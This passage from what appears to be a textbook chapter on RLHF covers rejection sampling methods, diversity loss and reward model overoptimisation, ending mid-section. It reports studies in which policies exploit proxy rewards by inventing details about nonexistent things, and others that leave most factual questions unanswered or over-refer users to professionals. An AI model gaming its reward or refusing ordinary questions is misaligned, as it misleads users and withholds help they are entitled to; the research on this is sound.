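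The study also included one round of RAFT. A larger gold reward model compared each method's outputs with reference responses. On summaries, RAFT won 68.5% of these comparisons, DPO-style training on pairs from the plain SFT policy won 78.1%, and RSO won 82.2%. On dialogue, the figures were 40.0%, 58.7% and 59.2%. By this measure, most of the improvement over RAFT came from using pairs, and RSO's sampling added less. However, the gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the proxy, so the two may share errors. Human raters, who did not see RAFT's outputs, clearly preferred RSO. On summaries, they also preferred DPO on the existing human comparisons to DPO on pairs from the SFT policy, by 21% to 10% of choices, the reverse of the gold model's ranking.

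BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, keeps the best-of-n target but changes the loss. Sessa and colleagues combine KL(B, π), which SFT minimises, with the opposite direction KL(π, B), which an algorithm can estimate only from the policy's own fresh samples. For long responses, B(y|x) is about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times the original probability. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n − 1 shows that minimising KL(π, B) means maximising

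average of log u − (1/(n − 1)) × KL(π, π_ref).

This is the usual RLHF objective with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), or 0.067 for n = 16. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7, so the objective mainly discourages bad responses. Only the ranking of scores matters, so the result doesn't change if retraining shifts or stretches the reward model's scores but keeps responses in the same order. In the summarisation experiment, the combined loss raised reward percentiles well above those from SFT on winners alone.

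The practical version, J-BOND, samples one response from the policy and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights. It fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor response and penalises the policy's own response if it scores below both. Google used J-BOND for its open Gemma 1.1 models. Because the anchor follows the policy, J-BOND repeats best-of-2 with no fixed endpoint, so developers have to choose when to stop training.

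| Method | What the policy trains on | What it uses that RAFT discards |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | The best response to each prompt | – |
| ReST | All responses above a rising threshold | Other good responses |
| RS-DPO | All pairs with a large enough score gap | Poor responses, as examples to avoid |
| RSO | Pairs of responses accepted at random according to score | Sizes of score differences, and the loser of each pair |
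| BOND | Winners, plus fresh samples from the policy | The policy's current weak responses and their rank |

RAFT and ReST need only one model in memory at a time, and the team can read the whole training set before using it. RS-DPO and RSO also work from a stored dataset, but DPO's loss needs the reference policy's probabilities. BOND has to sample during training, so it loses much of the simplicity that makes fine-tuning on selected responses attractive.

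### Comparisons with PPO and GRPO

The early comparisons disagree, partly because of their designs. Dong and colleagues found RAFT better than PPO, with a final reward of 2.29 against 2.16 for PPO's highest-scoring run. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred RAFT to that run 44 times and PPO 32 times, with 24 ties. But PPO must hold four models in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function), so on their hardware they could train only a small set of added weights with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model. Gulcehre and colleagues report 71.6 for PPO and 77.8 for a ReST run with about as much training data. PPO's translations also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which suggests that PPO was exploiting the reward model. Khaki and colleagues, by contrast, found PPO better than SFT on winners when they used Anthropic's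 dialogue prompts.

"Rejection sampling" in such comparisons can mean quite different amounts of training. Dong and colleagues ran it for ten iterations or more, Liu and colleagues for one round, and Khaki and colleagues for a single SFT step. Lambert notes that the method has no standard implementation and that teams apply it at several points, including after reinforcement learning. A weak result may just mean that the rejection sampling baseline was stopped early.

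*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes a more even comparison on mathematics problems, where a program that checks the final answer replaces the learned reward model. The comparison includes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a successor to PPO that has no value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and weights each response by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response of four is correct and the rewards are +1 and −1, the correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes responses with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable.

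The researchers sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems per iteration and tuned every method separately. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
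| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Each iteration of RAFT takes several training steps on the same samples, so after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced them. RAFT++ corrects this small flaw by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it caps the ratio as PPO does. The weighting needs the cap, since without it the method did worse than plain RAFT. With both, RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller, even though it trains only on correct responses.

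Reinforce, the simplest policy-gradient method, trains towards correct responses and away from wrong ones with equal weight. On the Llama model it did worse than RAFT, so training on the rejected responses can hurt performance. Xiong and colleagues traced most of the harm to problems where all four responses were wrong. Removing these problems gave Reinforce its largest improvement. GRPO removes them automatically, since it gives responses zero weight when all four rewards are equal. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this made little difference.

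That filter depends on exact ties, and a learned reward model rarely gives four bad responses the same score. If their scores are −1.50, −1.51, −1.52 and −1.53, dividing by the standard deviation turns these trivial differences into weights about as large as those for a real success and three failures. With a learned reward model, GRPO can avoid this by dropping groups with a very small spread of scores or by skipping the division.

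RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed down at around iteration 100, and finished slightly behind. The early phase matters more for a pipeline that replaces its reward model every round, because a policy shouldn't train for long against one reward model. SFT on winners is a sensible default for such short rounds, especially when memory is tight or several models will learn from the same samples. Dong and colleagues tested sharing samples between models with a 2.7-billion-parameter model that started at a reward of −1.23. It reached 0.21 when it trained on its own winners and 0.74 when it trained on those of the 7-billion-parameter model. Methods that use rejected responses are more worthwhile when the reward is reliable enough for hundreds of iterations, as it is in mathematics with an answer checker.

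*ReST-RL* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses reward-based filtering to select the beginnings of responses, then has the policy write new endings and learn from them through online reinforcement learning. On coding benchmarks, this did better than both GRPO alone and a version of ReST with DPO.

### Loss of diversity over rounds

Selection is meant to reduce variety somewhat by removing bad responses, but equally good responses should remain. If two responses tie for the highest score and the team breaks ties at random, best-of-n returns them in the same proportion as the policy generates them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective also preserves such proportions.

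Actual rounds lose good responses in at least two ways, one of which is chance. If one winner in a thousand has an unusual but valid style, a set of 2,048 winners will contain about two examples on average, but has a 13% chance of containing none. After a few such rounds, the style may be too rare to come up at all.

The other is a low sampling temperature, which sharpens the policy's distribution without any involvement from the reward model. Sampling at 0.7 changes an 80/20 choice between two tokens to 88/12, and SFT then trains the policy to reproduce the 88/12 split at temperature 1. Sampling from the new policy at 0.7 gives 94/6, and a third round gives 98/2.

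Dong and colleagues' measurements fit this calculation. They measured the share of distinct words in 100-word stretches of text, which was 0.597 for the starting policy. After RAFT with eight samples per prompt, it was 0.581 at a temperature of 0.7, 0.588 at 0.85 and 0.605 at 1.0. The higher temperature reduced the final average reward only slightly, from 2.20 to 2.14, and using 32 samples per prompt more than made up the difference.

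However, varied wording can hide a narrow range of ideas. Xiong and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across possible next tokens. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and RAFT++ improved more slowly once entropy was low. The researchers concluded that the wrong responses in GRPO's training help keep the policy exploring. Raising the cap on how much a token's probability can increase from a factor of 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy steadier in RAFT++ and improved its later results.

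Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that even entropy does not capture the important changes. They measured how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, and how many different strategies its attempts contain. They studied a related method in which a copy of the model that has seen one correct response guides the model's training. On science questions this method beat GRPO on single attempts, but further attempts solved few additional problems. In a path-finding task that allowed several routes, the model learned the easy ones and failed completely on test problems that required the others. SFT on winners has no guiding copy, so the size of the effect may differ, but the same measurements apply. A team that tracks only single-attempt accuracy would not notice the lost strategies.

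Less variety also weakens the next round. If the spread of scores halves, the same number of samples raises the score by half as much. The loss is not always severe. In Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments, the best fine-tuned policy needed fewer than ten samples to match the supervised model's best-of-200, and its reward kept rising with more samples. To track the loss, a team can draw 16 responses to each of the same few hundred prompts after every round and record the number of different answers and the spread of scores per prompt. The same reward model should score every round, since retraining can change the scale. This check won't catch every kind of narrowing. Llama 2's developers, for example, found that later versions had lost some earlier skills.

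## Why a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy improves

Selecting the highest-scoring responses and fine-tuning on them raises the reward model's score. This score is called the *proxy reward* because it matters only as a stand-in for quality. The *gold reward* is the score from the standard that the reward model should imitate, which is human judgement in practice and often a larger reward model in experiments. Early in training, the two rewards usually rise together. Later, the gold reward often levels off or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, a pattern known as *overoptimisation*.

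The reward model's score and the true reward diverge for three reasons. As the policy improves, it starts to produce responses unlike the reward model's training data. More of its responses are good, and good responses are harder to tell apart than responses of mixed quality. Selecting the highest-scoring response also tends to select the one whose score is most inflated by error.

### Responses unlike the training data

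Suppose summaries improve with length up to 100 words and get worse beyond that, and the first policy writes between 20 and 80 words. A simple reward model may learn that longer is better. That rule fits every comparison in its data, so more comparisons of that policy's summaries will not correct it. A policy trained on the reward model's scores will eventually write more than 100 words.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the general argument. Even with unlimited comparisons, training finds the weights with the lowest average loss on the first policy's responses. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly, other weights will usually have a lower loss on a later policy's responses, and more data from the first policy will not remove this error.

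The remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, with each comparison's loss multiplied by the new policy's probability of producing that pair of responses divided by the old policy's. Pairs that resemble the new policy's output therefore count for more. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, retraining the reward model twice in this way raised the win rate against reference summaries to 73.6%, from 62.9% with ordinary PPO.

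That result supports the diagnosis less strongly than it appears to. Probability ratios for whole responses vary so much that the method raises them to the power 0.001. As a result, a pair that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy keeps 90% of its weight. The method also updates the reference policy for the KL penalty at each retraining. In a single-seed test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for the full method with one retraining.

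Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how much damage such a shift can do:

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × (reward model's typical error on its training distribution).

The typical error is a root mean square. C is also a root mean square, taken over the training data, of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability in the training data. If the two distributions are the same, C is 1. For best-of-n, the ratio is about n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the response's percentile, which gives C = n/√(2n − 1). C is therefore 2.9 for n = 16 and 45 for n = 4,096, which is the selection strength of three rounds of best-of-16 if the policy copies the result of each round perfectly.

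The bound is too loose to forecast the actual error. C is always at least e^(KL/2), or 148 at a divergence of 10 nats. A typical error of 0.1 therefore gives a limit of about 15 or more, but rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1 anyway. The theory is more useful for showing that a change of prompts contributes its own factor to C. A team that collects comparisons on one mix of prompts and trains the policy on another adds to the shift before the policy changes.

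A shift in the policy's answers does not always make the reward less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on rewards from a judge model whose scores had been calibrated as probabilities of correctness. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's accuracy as measured against an answer key, even though the judge had not been calibrated on that policy's answers. But the run was short, and the questions had definite answers.

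### Good responses are harder to tell apart

A reward model can lose accuracy even when its errors stay the same size. Suppose that the quality of responses to a prompt and the scoring errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If training removes the worst responses and halves the standard deviation of quality, it ranks only 65% correctly.

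Reward model mistakes among the best responses also do the most harm. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective when rewards are percentiles between 0 and 1. This policy multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u in proportion to e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, responses that the reward model places in its top tenth make up 63% of the new policy's output, and those in its bottom tenth make up less than 0.01%, so the order of the bottom tenth hardly matters.

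In one set of calculations, a proxy that reversed the order of the best responses looked acceptable at small divergence, but its win rate collapsed as divergence grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly came close to the ideal at moderate divergence.

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy at both ends of the quality range. Their reward was a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. Rubrics written from the prompt alone agreed with a stronger judge on 66.2% of pairs of responses from a weak model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a strong one. The errors include ties, where a rubric gave both responses the same score, so 40.3% does not mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Revising the rubrics to separate pairs of very good responses raised agreement on the strong model's pairs to as much as 49.2%.

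Policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics revised using several varied pairs declined much later. Learned reward models have a similar weakness, and Bai and colleagues found theirs less reliable at high scores.

### The highest score also selects the largest error

Even a reward model that is equally accurate everywhere overrates the responses it selects. Suppose that

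proxy reward = quality + noise,

where the noise is independent of quality and averages zero. If both follow normal distributions, the average quality of responses with proxy reward c is

μ + (c − μ) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where μ is the average quality of all responses. If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is one half. Proxy scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner of best-of-16, at 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, scores about 2.5. On average, 1.25 of that is quality and 1.25 is error. With 64 samples, the winner scores 3.3, of which 1.65 is quality.

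Under these assumptions the proxy overstates the gain, but quality still rises with n. If quality falls, either the noise has a different distribution or the reward model has some other flaw.

One possibility is that the reward model makes rare but very large errors. Suppose one response in a thousand contains something that raises its score by 10 regardless of quality. The chance that a pool includes at least one such response is 1.6% with 16 samples, 6% with 64 and 63% with 1,000. When the pool includes one, it gets the highest score, though its quality is usually ordinary.

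*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If errors are independent of quality and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually returns average quality to its starting level. If the errors' tail is instead sufficiently light and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. A KL penalty does not solve the heavy-tailed case, because a policy can gain an enormous average score by very rarely producing responses with extreme scores, which barely increases its KL divergence.

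Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 samples from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. The theorems about selection also assume that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers acknowledge is probably not true in practice.

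### How Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provided the foundational measurement of this problem. Fitting curves to human judgements would have taken a very large number of labels, so the researchers replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

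They scaled the gold scores to a variance of one and set the initial policy's average to zero. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning with PPO.

The coefficients α and β must be fitted for each reward model and each optimisation method. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty's coefficient. In both laws, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β times that distance. The reinforcement learning law cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

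The researchers chose the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted new results well at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The trend appears only in averages, though. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold. At 30,000 samples, an answer about potholes had the highest score on both measures.

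β declined smoothly as proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α barely depended on proxy size, but small changes in β have a large effect on the peak. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to 20.1 and raises the peak reward from 3.1 to 5.0.

More data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

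The larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a limit in nats that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. Its effect resembled stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

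"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, and associates this effect with β. Selecting for noise in the proxy reward explains why even the early gain in gold reward is smaller than the gain in proxy reward, and the paper associates that loss with α.

### The prediction for several rounds

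Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. Suppose that k rounds together cover a distance d, with a fresh reward model for each step of d/k. If every round follows the same law from its own starting point, each one adds

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k, and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k, gives

R = d(α − β log d) + β d log k.

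The last term is the benefit of using k rounds. It contains β but not α, so, under the researchers' interpretation, retraining reduces the harm from unfamiliar responses but leaves the loss from selecting noise unchanged.

With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives 10 × (1 − 0.3 × 2.303), or about 3.1. Using four rounds instead of one adds 0.3 × 10 × log 4, or about 4.2, for a total of about 7.3.

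These figures assume a fixed total distance. If the policy instead stops at the distance that maximizes reward for k rounds, both that distance, k × exp(α/β − 1), and the peak reward, kβ × exp(α/β − 1), are proportional to k.

| Rounds | Gold reward at d = 10 | Distance at the peak | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 41 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 103 | 30.9 |

The gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the initial policy's scores, so ten rounds would raise the average response's score by 31 standard deviations. This prediction is unrealistic, and it depends on two assumptions that the researchers state.

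The first is that α and β stay constant. This requires every round to offer as much room for improvement as the first, and every new reward model to judge its policy's responses as well as the first one judged the original policy's. But a policy that already answers most prompts well has less to gain, and responses from later rounds are harder to tell apart. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds and found that gains diminished after the third.

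The other assumption is that distances add up, so that four steps of 10.3 take the policy 41 from its starting point. This requires every round to move the policy in the same direction, but a round that corrects an earlier mistake may move it back towards the start. If the steps were unrelated, the divergences, rather than their square roots, might add up, and the final distance would be about 21.

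The formula also fails when the steps become very short, because the law has infinite slope at zero. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy at a divergence of K nats can gain more than σ√(2K). At d = 10, or 100 nats, the limit is 14.1 standard deviations. With 100 rounds the formula gives 16.9, which is impossible under that assumption. Gao and colleagues expected this and said that the result could hold only up to some number of rounds. The formula is useful as an argument for retraining, but not for choosing k.

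### Whether the fitted laws have held up

The early rise with the square root of the divergence has held up well, and the bound from Aouad and colleagues helps explain it. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, which gives a bound of 1.92 standard deviations, close to the 1.77 that a perfect reward model would achieve. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a related bound for soft best-of-n, with one term for the square root of the divergence and another for the reward model's error. Sharper selection increases both terms, so an intermediate setting is best when the reward model makes mistakes.

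Evidence for the exact shape of the fall is weaker. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods. They trained summarisation models of three sizes at seven penalty strengths and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The smallest model overoptimised most. With weak penalties, the largest model did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

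The law with log d fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the log law. The experiments therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula describes it.

Some reward errors make the true reward fall from the start of optimisation, without an initial rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of best-of-n exactly for a small set of possible outputs with an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, and the true reward rises to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10. Another proxy overrates a common output, and the true reward falls from the start. The largest overestimate is 0.9 in both cases, so its size alone is not enough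 to predict whether a little optimisation will help.

With a KL penalty, the gold reward may level off without falling much. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against proxy reward models from both families. The gold reward stopped improving, but it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Of the gain in proxy reward, 41% to 66% had no matching gain in gold reward. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since a penalised policy may settle before the gold reward starts to fall.

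Behaviour can change seriously even when the average is stable. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. The policies trained against the Qwen proxy, which scored confident details highly, invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama proxy invented less, but the Qwen policy left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered and the Llama policy left 98%, usually explaining how to look the answer up.

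Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection also exploited the Qwen proxy differently. When a Qwen policy was trained against the proxy with reinforcement learning, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain. Best-of-n selection from the original policy showed no such effect, even with 256 samples. Reinforcement learning can make a rare pattern common, whereas best-of-n can only choose among responses the policy already produces. Rejection sampling over several rounds can also make rare patterns common, because each round fine-tunes the policy on the responses it has just selected. A best-of-n test on the first policy may therefore miss reward model flaws that later rounds will exploit.

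Aouad and colleagues measured how peak gold reward depends on the amount of comparison data, a relation that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

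Because growth is this slow, collecting more comparisons of the same kind yields little for the effort. If the curve continues, gaining as much again as the increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons produced would take more than a billion. In the theory, the best divergence also grows only with log M, so a tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

The theory assumes, however, that the team chooses which pairs to label without knowing their rewards. Collecting comparisons in rounds breaks that assumption, because earlier labels have shaped the policy that produces the next pairs. Aouad and colleagues leave this case open. New comparisons from an improved policy can cover responses that would rarely appear even in a larger sample from the first policy, so they may be much more useful than the curve suggests.

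## Collecting new comparisons from the latest policy

A new comparison corrects the reward model most when it includes a response that the model scores too highly. Suppose the reward model scores response A at 3 and response B at 1. If a labeller prefers B, the update is 7.4 times as strong as if they prefer A, and it lowers A's score relative to B's. Best-of-n tends to select responses like A, and fine-tuning on them makes them more common. New labels can prevent this only if labellers see A or similar responses.

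The team therefore has to decide which policies and prompts to sample from, which two responses to show, who labels them, and how many labels to collect before retraining.

### Which versions of the policy to sample

In 2022, Bai and colleagues attributed their reward models' unreliability at high scores to a lack of data in that range. They expected to get this data from newer policies, which had been trained to score highly. They collected comparisons in three stages, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters.

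| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-n from the starting model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF policies | 22,000 | 0 |

The starting model behaved much like a plain language model prompted with examples of good dialogue. In the second stage, a reward model trained on the base data chose the responses. The third stage lasted about five weeks. About once a week, the researchers mixed the newest comparisons with the older ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, trained new policies against those reward models, and gave the new policies to the crowdworkers. They collected about 4,400 new comparisons a week on average.

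RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, which would also make the comparison data less varied. The researchers partly countered this by deploying several snapshots at once, from different points in training and from different weeks. A crowdworker could see two responses from the same snapshot or from two different ones. Comparisons between snapshots also showed whether the newer ones were better.

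Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting online policies to ones trained on the first two datasets alone. But the online policies also benefited from about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 base comparisons and another on about 15,000 from each of the three datasets, then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data.

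The experiment rules out dataset size as the explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the online data from that of the rejection-sampling data, which made up another third of the mixture. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved, so the later labels may have been better. The result supports collecting comparisons between better responses, but it is weaker evidence that those responses must come from the latest policy.

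### What the falling accuracies mean

Bai and colleagues also tested their final reward model on held-out comparisons from each dataset. It predicted 74% of the labels correctly on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data. The later comparisons were harder to predict. The lower accuracy on them doesn't show a reward model going stale as the policy improves, because this one model had trained on comparisons from every source.

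Modestly smaller quality differences between responses would be enough to explain the fall in accuracy. If every pair had the same score gap and labellers chose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, an accuracy of 74% would correspond to a gap of 1.05, and 67% to a gap of 0.71. The online dataset was also the smallest, so the reward model had fewer online comparisons to learn from.

To measure how stale a reward model has become, a team can hold some of this week's comparisons out of training and test both last week's reward model and the retrained one on them. The difference in accuracy shows how much retraining helped on the current policy's responses.

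### When other models' responses are more useful

Comparisons between other models' responses are easy to get because large public datasets of them exist. In *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook's web version, Lambert says teams generally assume that on-policy comparisons are best. He notes that people use "on-policy" loosely here to mean responses from the current family of models, not only the newest checkpoint.

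Experiments with DPO show exceptions for weak policies. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only been through SFT improved more from pairs of responses by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from pairs of its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already received more training, improved more from their own responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found a similar split over two rounds. Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses, while the small model Phi-2 could get slightly worse when trained on its own responses.

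These exceptions matter less for a reward model. A policy trained with DPO gains little from pairs in which even the preferred response is poor, but a reward model has to score all of the policy's responses, including the poor ones. Responses from other sources can add variety to the data, but they can't show how labellers judge the current policy's particular tendencies.

### Prompts

The prompts for new comparisons should resemble those used to train the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, reports that PPO results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy were trained on different mixtures of prompts, even though the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

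In Anthropic's project, crowdworkers wrote the prompts in open-ended conversations, each of which produced about four comparisons. The response a crowdworker chose became part of the conversation, so earlier choices shaped later prompts. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers chose the better response, and conversations tended to improve. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful response, so conversations got worse.

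As a result, the harmlessness data contained almost no sophisticated replies to harmful requests beyond the first turn. The policy's harmlessness scores soon reached the top of the range in the data, while its helpfulness scores could still rise. Some early policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training, and they recommended that other teams have labellers choose the better response.

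A team can also direct labels to the prompts where its reward model makes mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this over eight iterations with comparisons from public datasets. They tested each new reward model on human-labelled comparisons and retrieved similar unverified comparisons for each one. They retrieved eight if the model gave the correct answer a probability p of 50% or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p was higher. A correct prediction made with 90% confidence therefore led to only one retrieved comparison. In multi-round RLHF, a team would sample new responses to similar prompts instead of searching a fixed pool.

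### Which two responses to pair

Two random samples rarely include the responses that matter most for best-of-n. Only 10% of random pairs contain a response from the policy's top 5%. If one response in each pair is instead the highest-scoring of 16 samples under the reward model, 56% of pairs contain a response that the reward model ranks in the policy's top 5%. Labeling the pair then tests whether that response belongs there.

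Pairing rules also affect the scale of the scores that a reward model learns. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derived this for a judge who always identifies the truly best of n responses. Let u be a response's percentile in true quality. If the losing response is an independent random sample, the learned score is

(n − 1) × log u + a constant.

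If the loser is the worst of another n samples, it is

(n − 1) × log(u/(1 − u)) + a constant.

Both scores rank responses correctly. With n = 4, the 99th percentile is only 0.3 above the 90th under the first formula, but 7.2 above it under the second. When the best and worst come from the same pool, as they do in practice, the scores approach these formulas as n grows.

A larger n widens the gaps between these scores, so the reward model can rank responses correctly even when it has few comparisons and estimates the scores only roughly. But it also narrows the range of comparisons, which matters more once data is plentiful. The best of 16 responses is on average at the 94th percentile, and the worst is at the 6th. Almost any rule that separates good responses from bad ones fits such pairs, and the pairs rarely compare two good responses. In a synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues,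 larger values of n gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, n = 2 beat n = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

On real prompts, a larger n helped when there were few comparisons. The advantage faded as data grew, but a small n never did better. Training on 2,048 comparisons with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 with n = 2. Pairing the best response with the worst beat pairing it with a random one only when data was scarce.

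Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large n when labels are expensive. They estimate that finding the best of n candidates takes about log₂ n comparisons, but a knockout tournament has log₂ n rounds and takes n − 1 comparisons. For n = 16 that is 15 comparisons, so 2,048 such pairs would need more than 30,000 human judgements. The advice works if a person can pick the best of many at a glance, as with images, or if the current reward model picks the candidates and a person labels only the final pair.

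### Pairing rules compared

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, ran the broadest direct comparison of pairing rules. They generated responses to about 60,000 prompts with 30 open models and had a large language model judge them. Some rules measured uncertainty by the disagreement among a set of small reward networks, retrained after each batch. For each rule, they trained a fresh reward model and, separately, a DPO policy. The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points, on RewardBench 2 for reward models and averaged over four benchmarks for policies.

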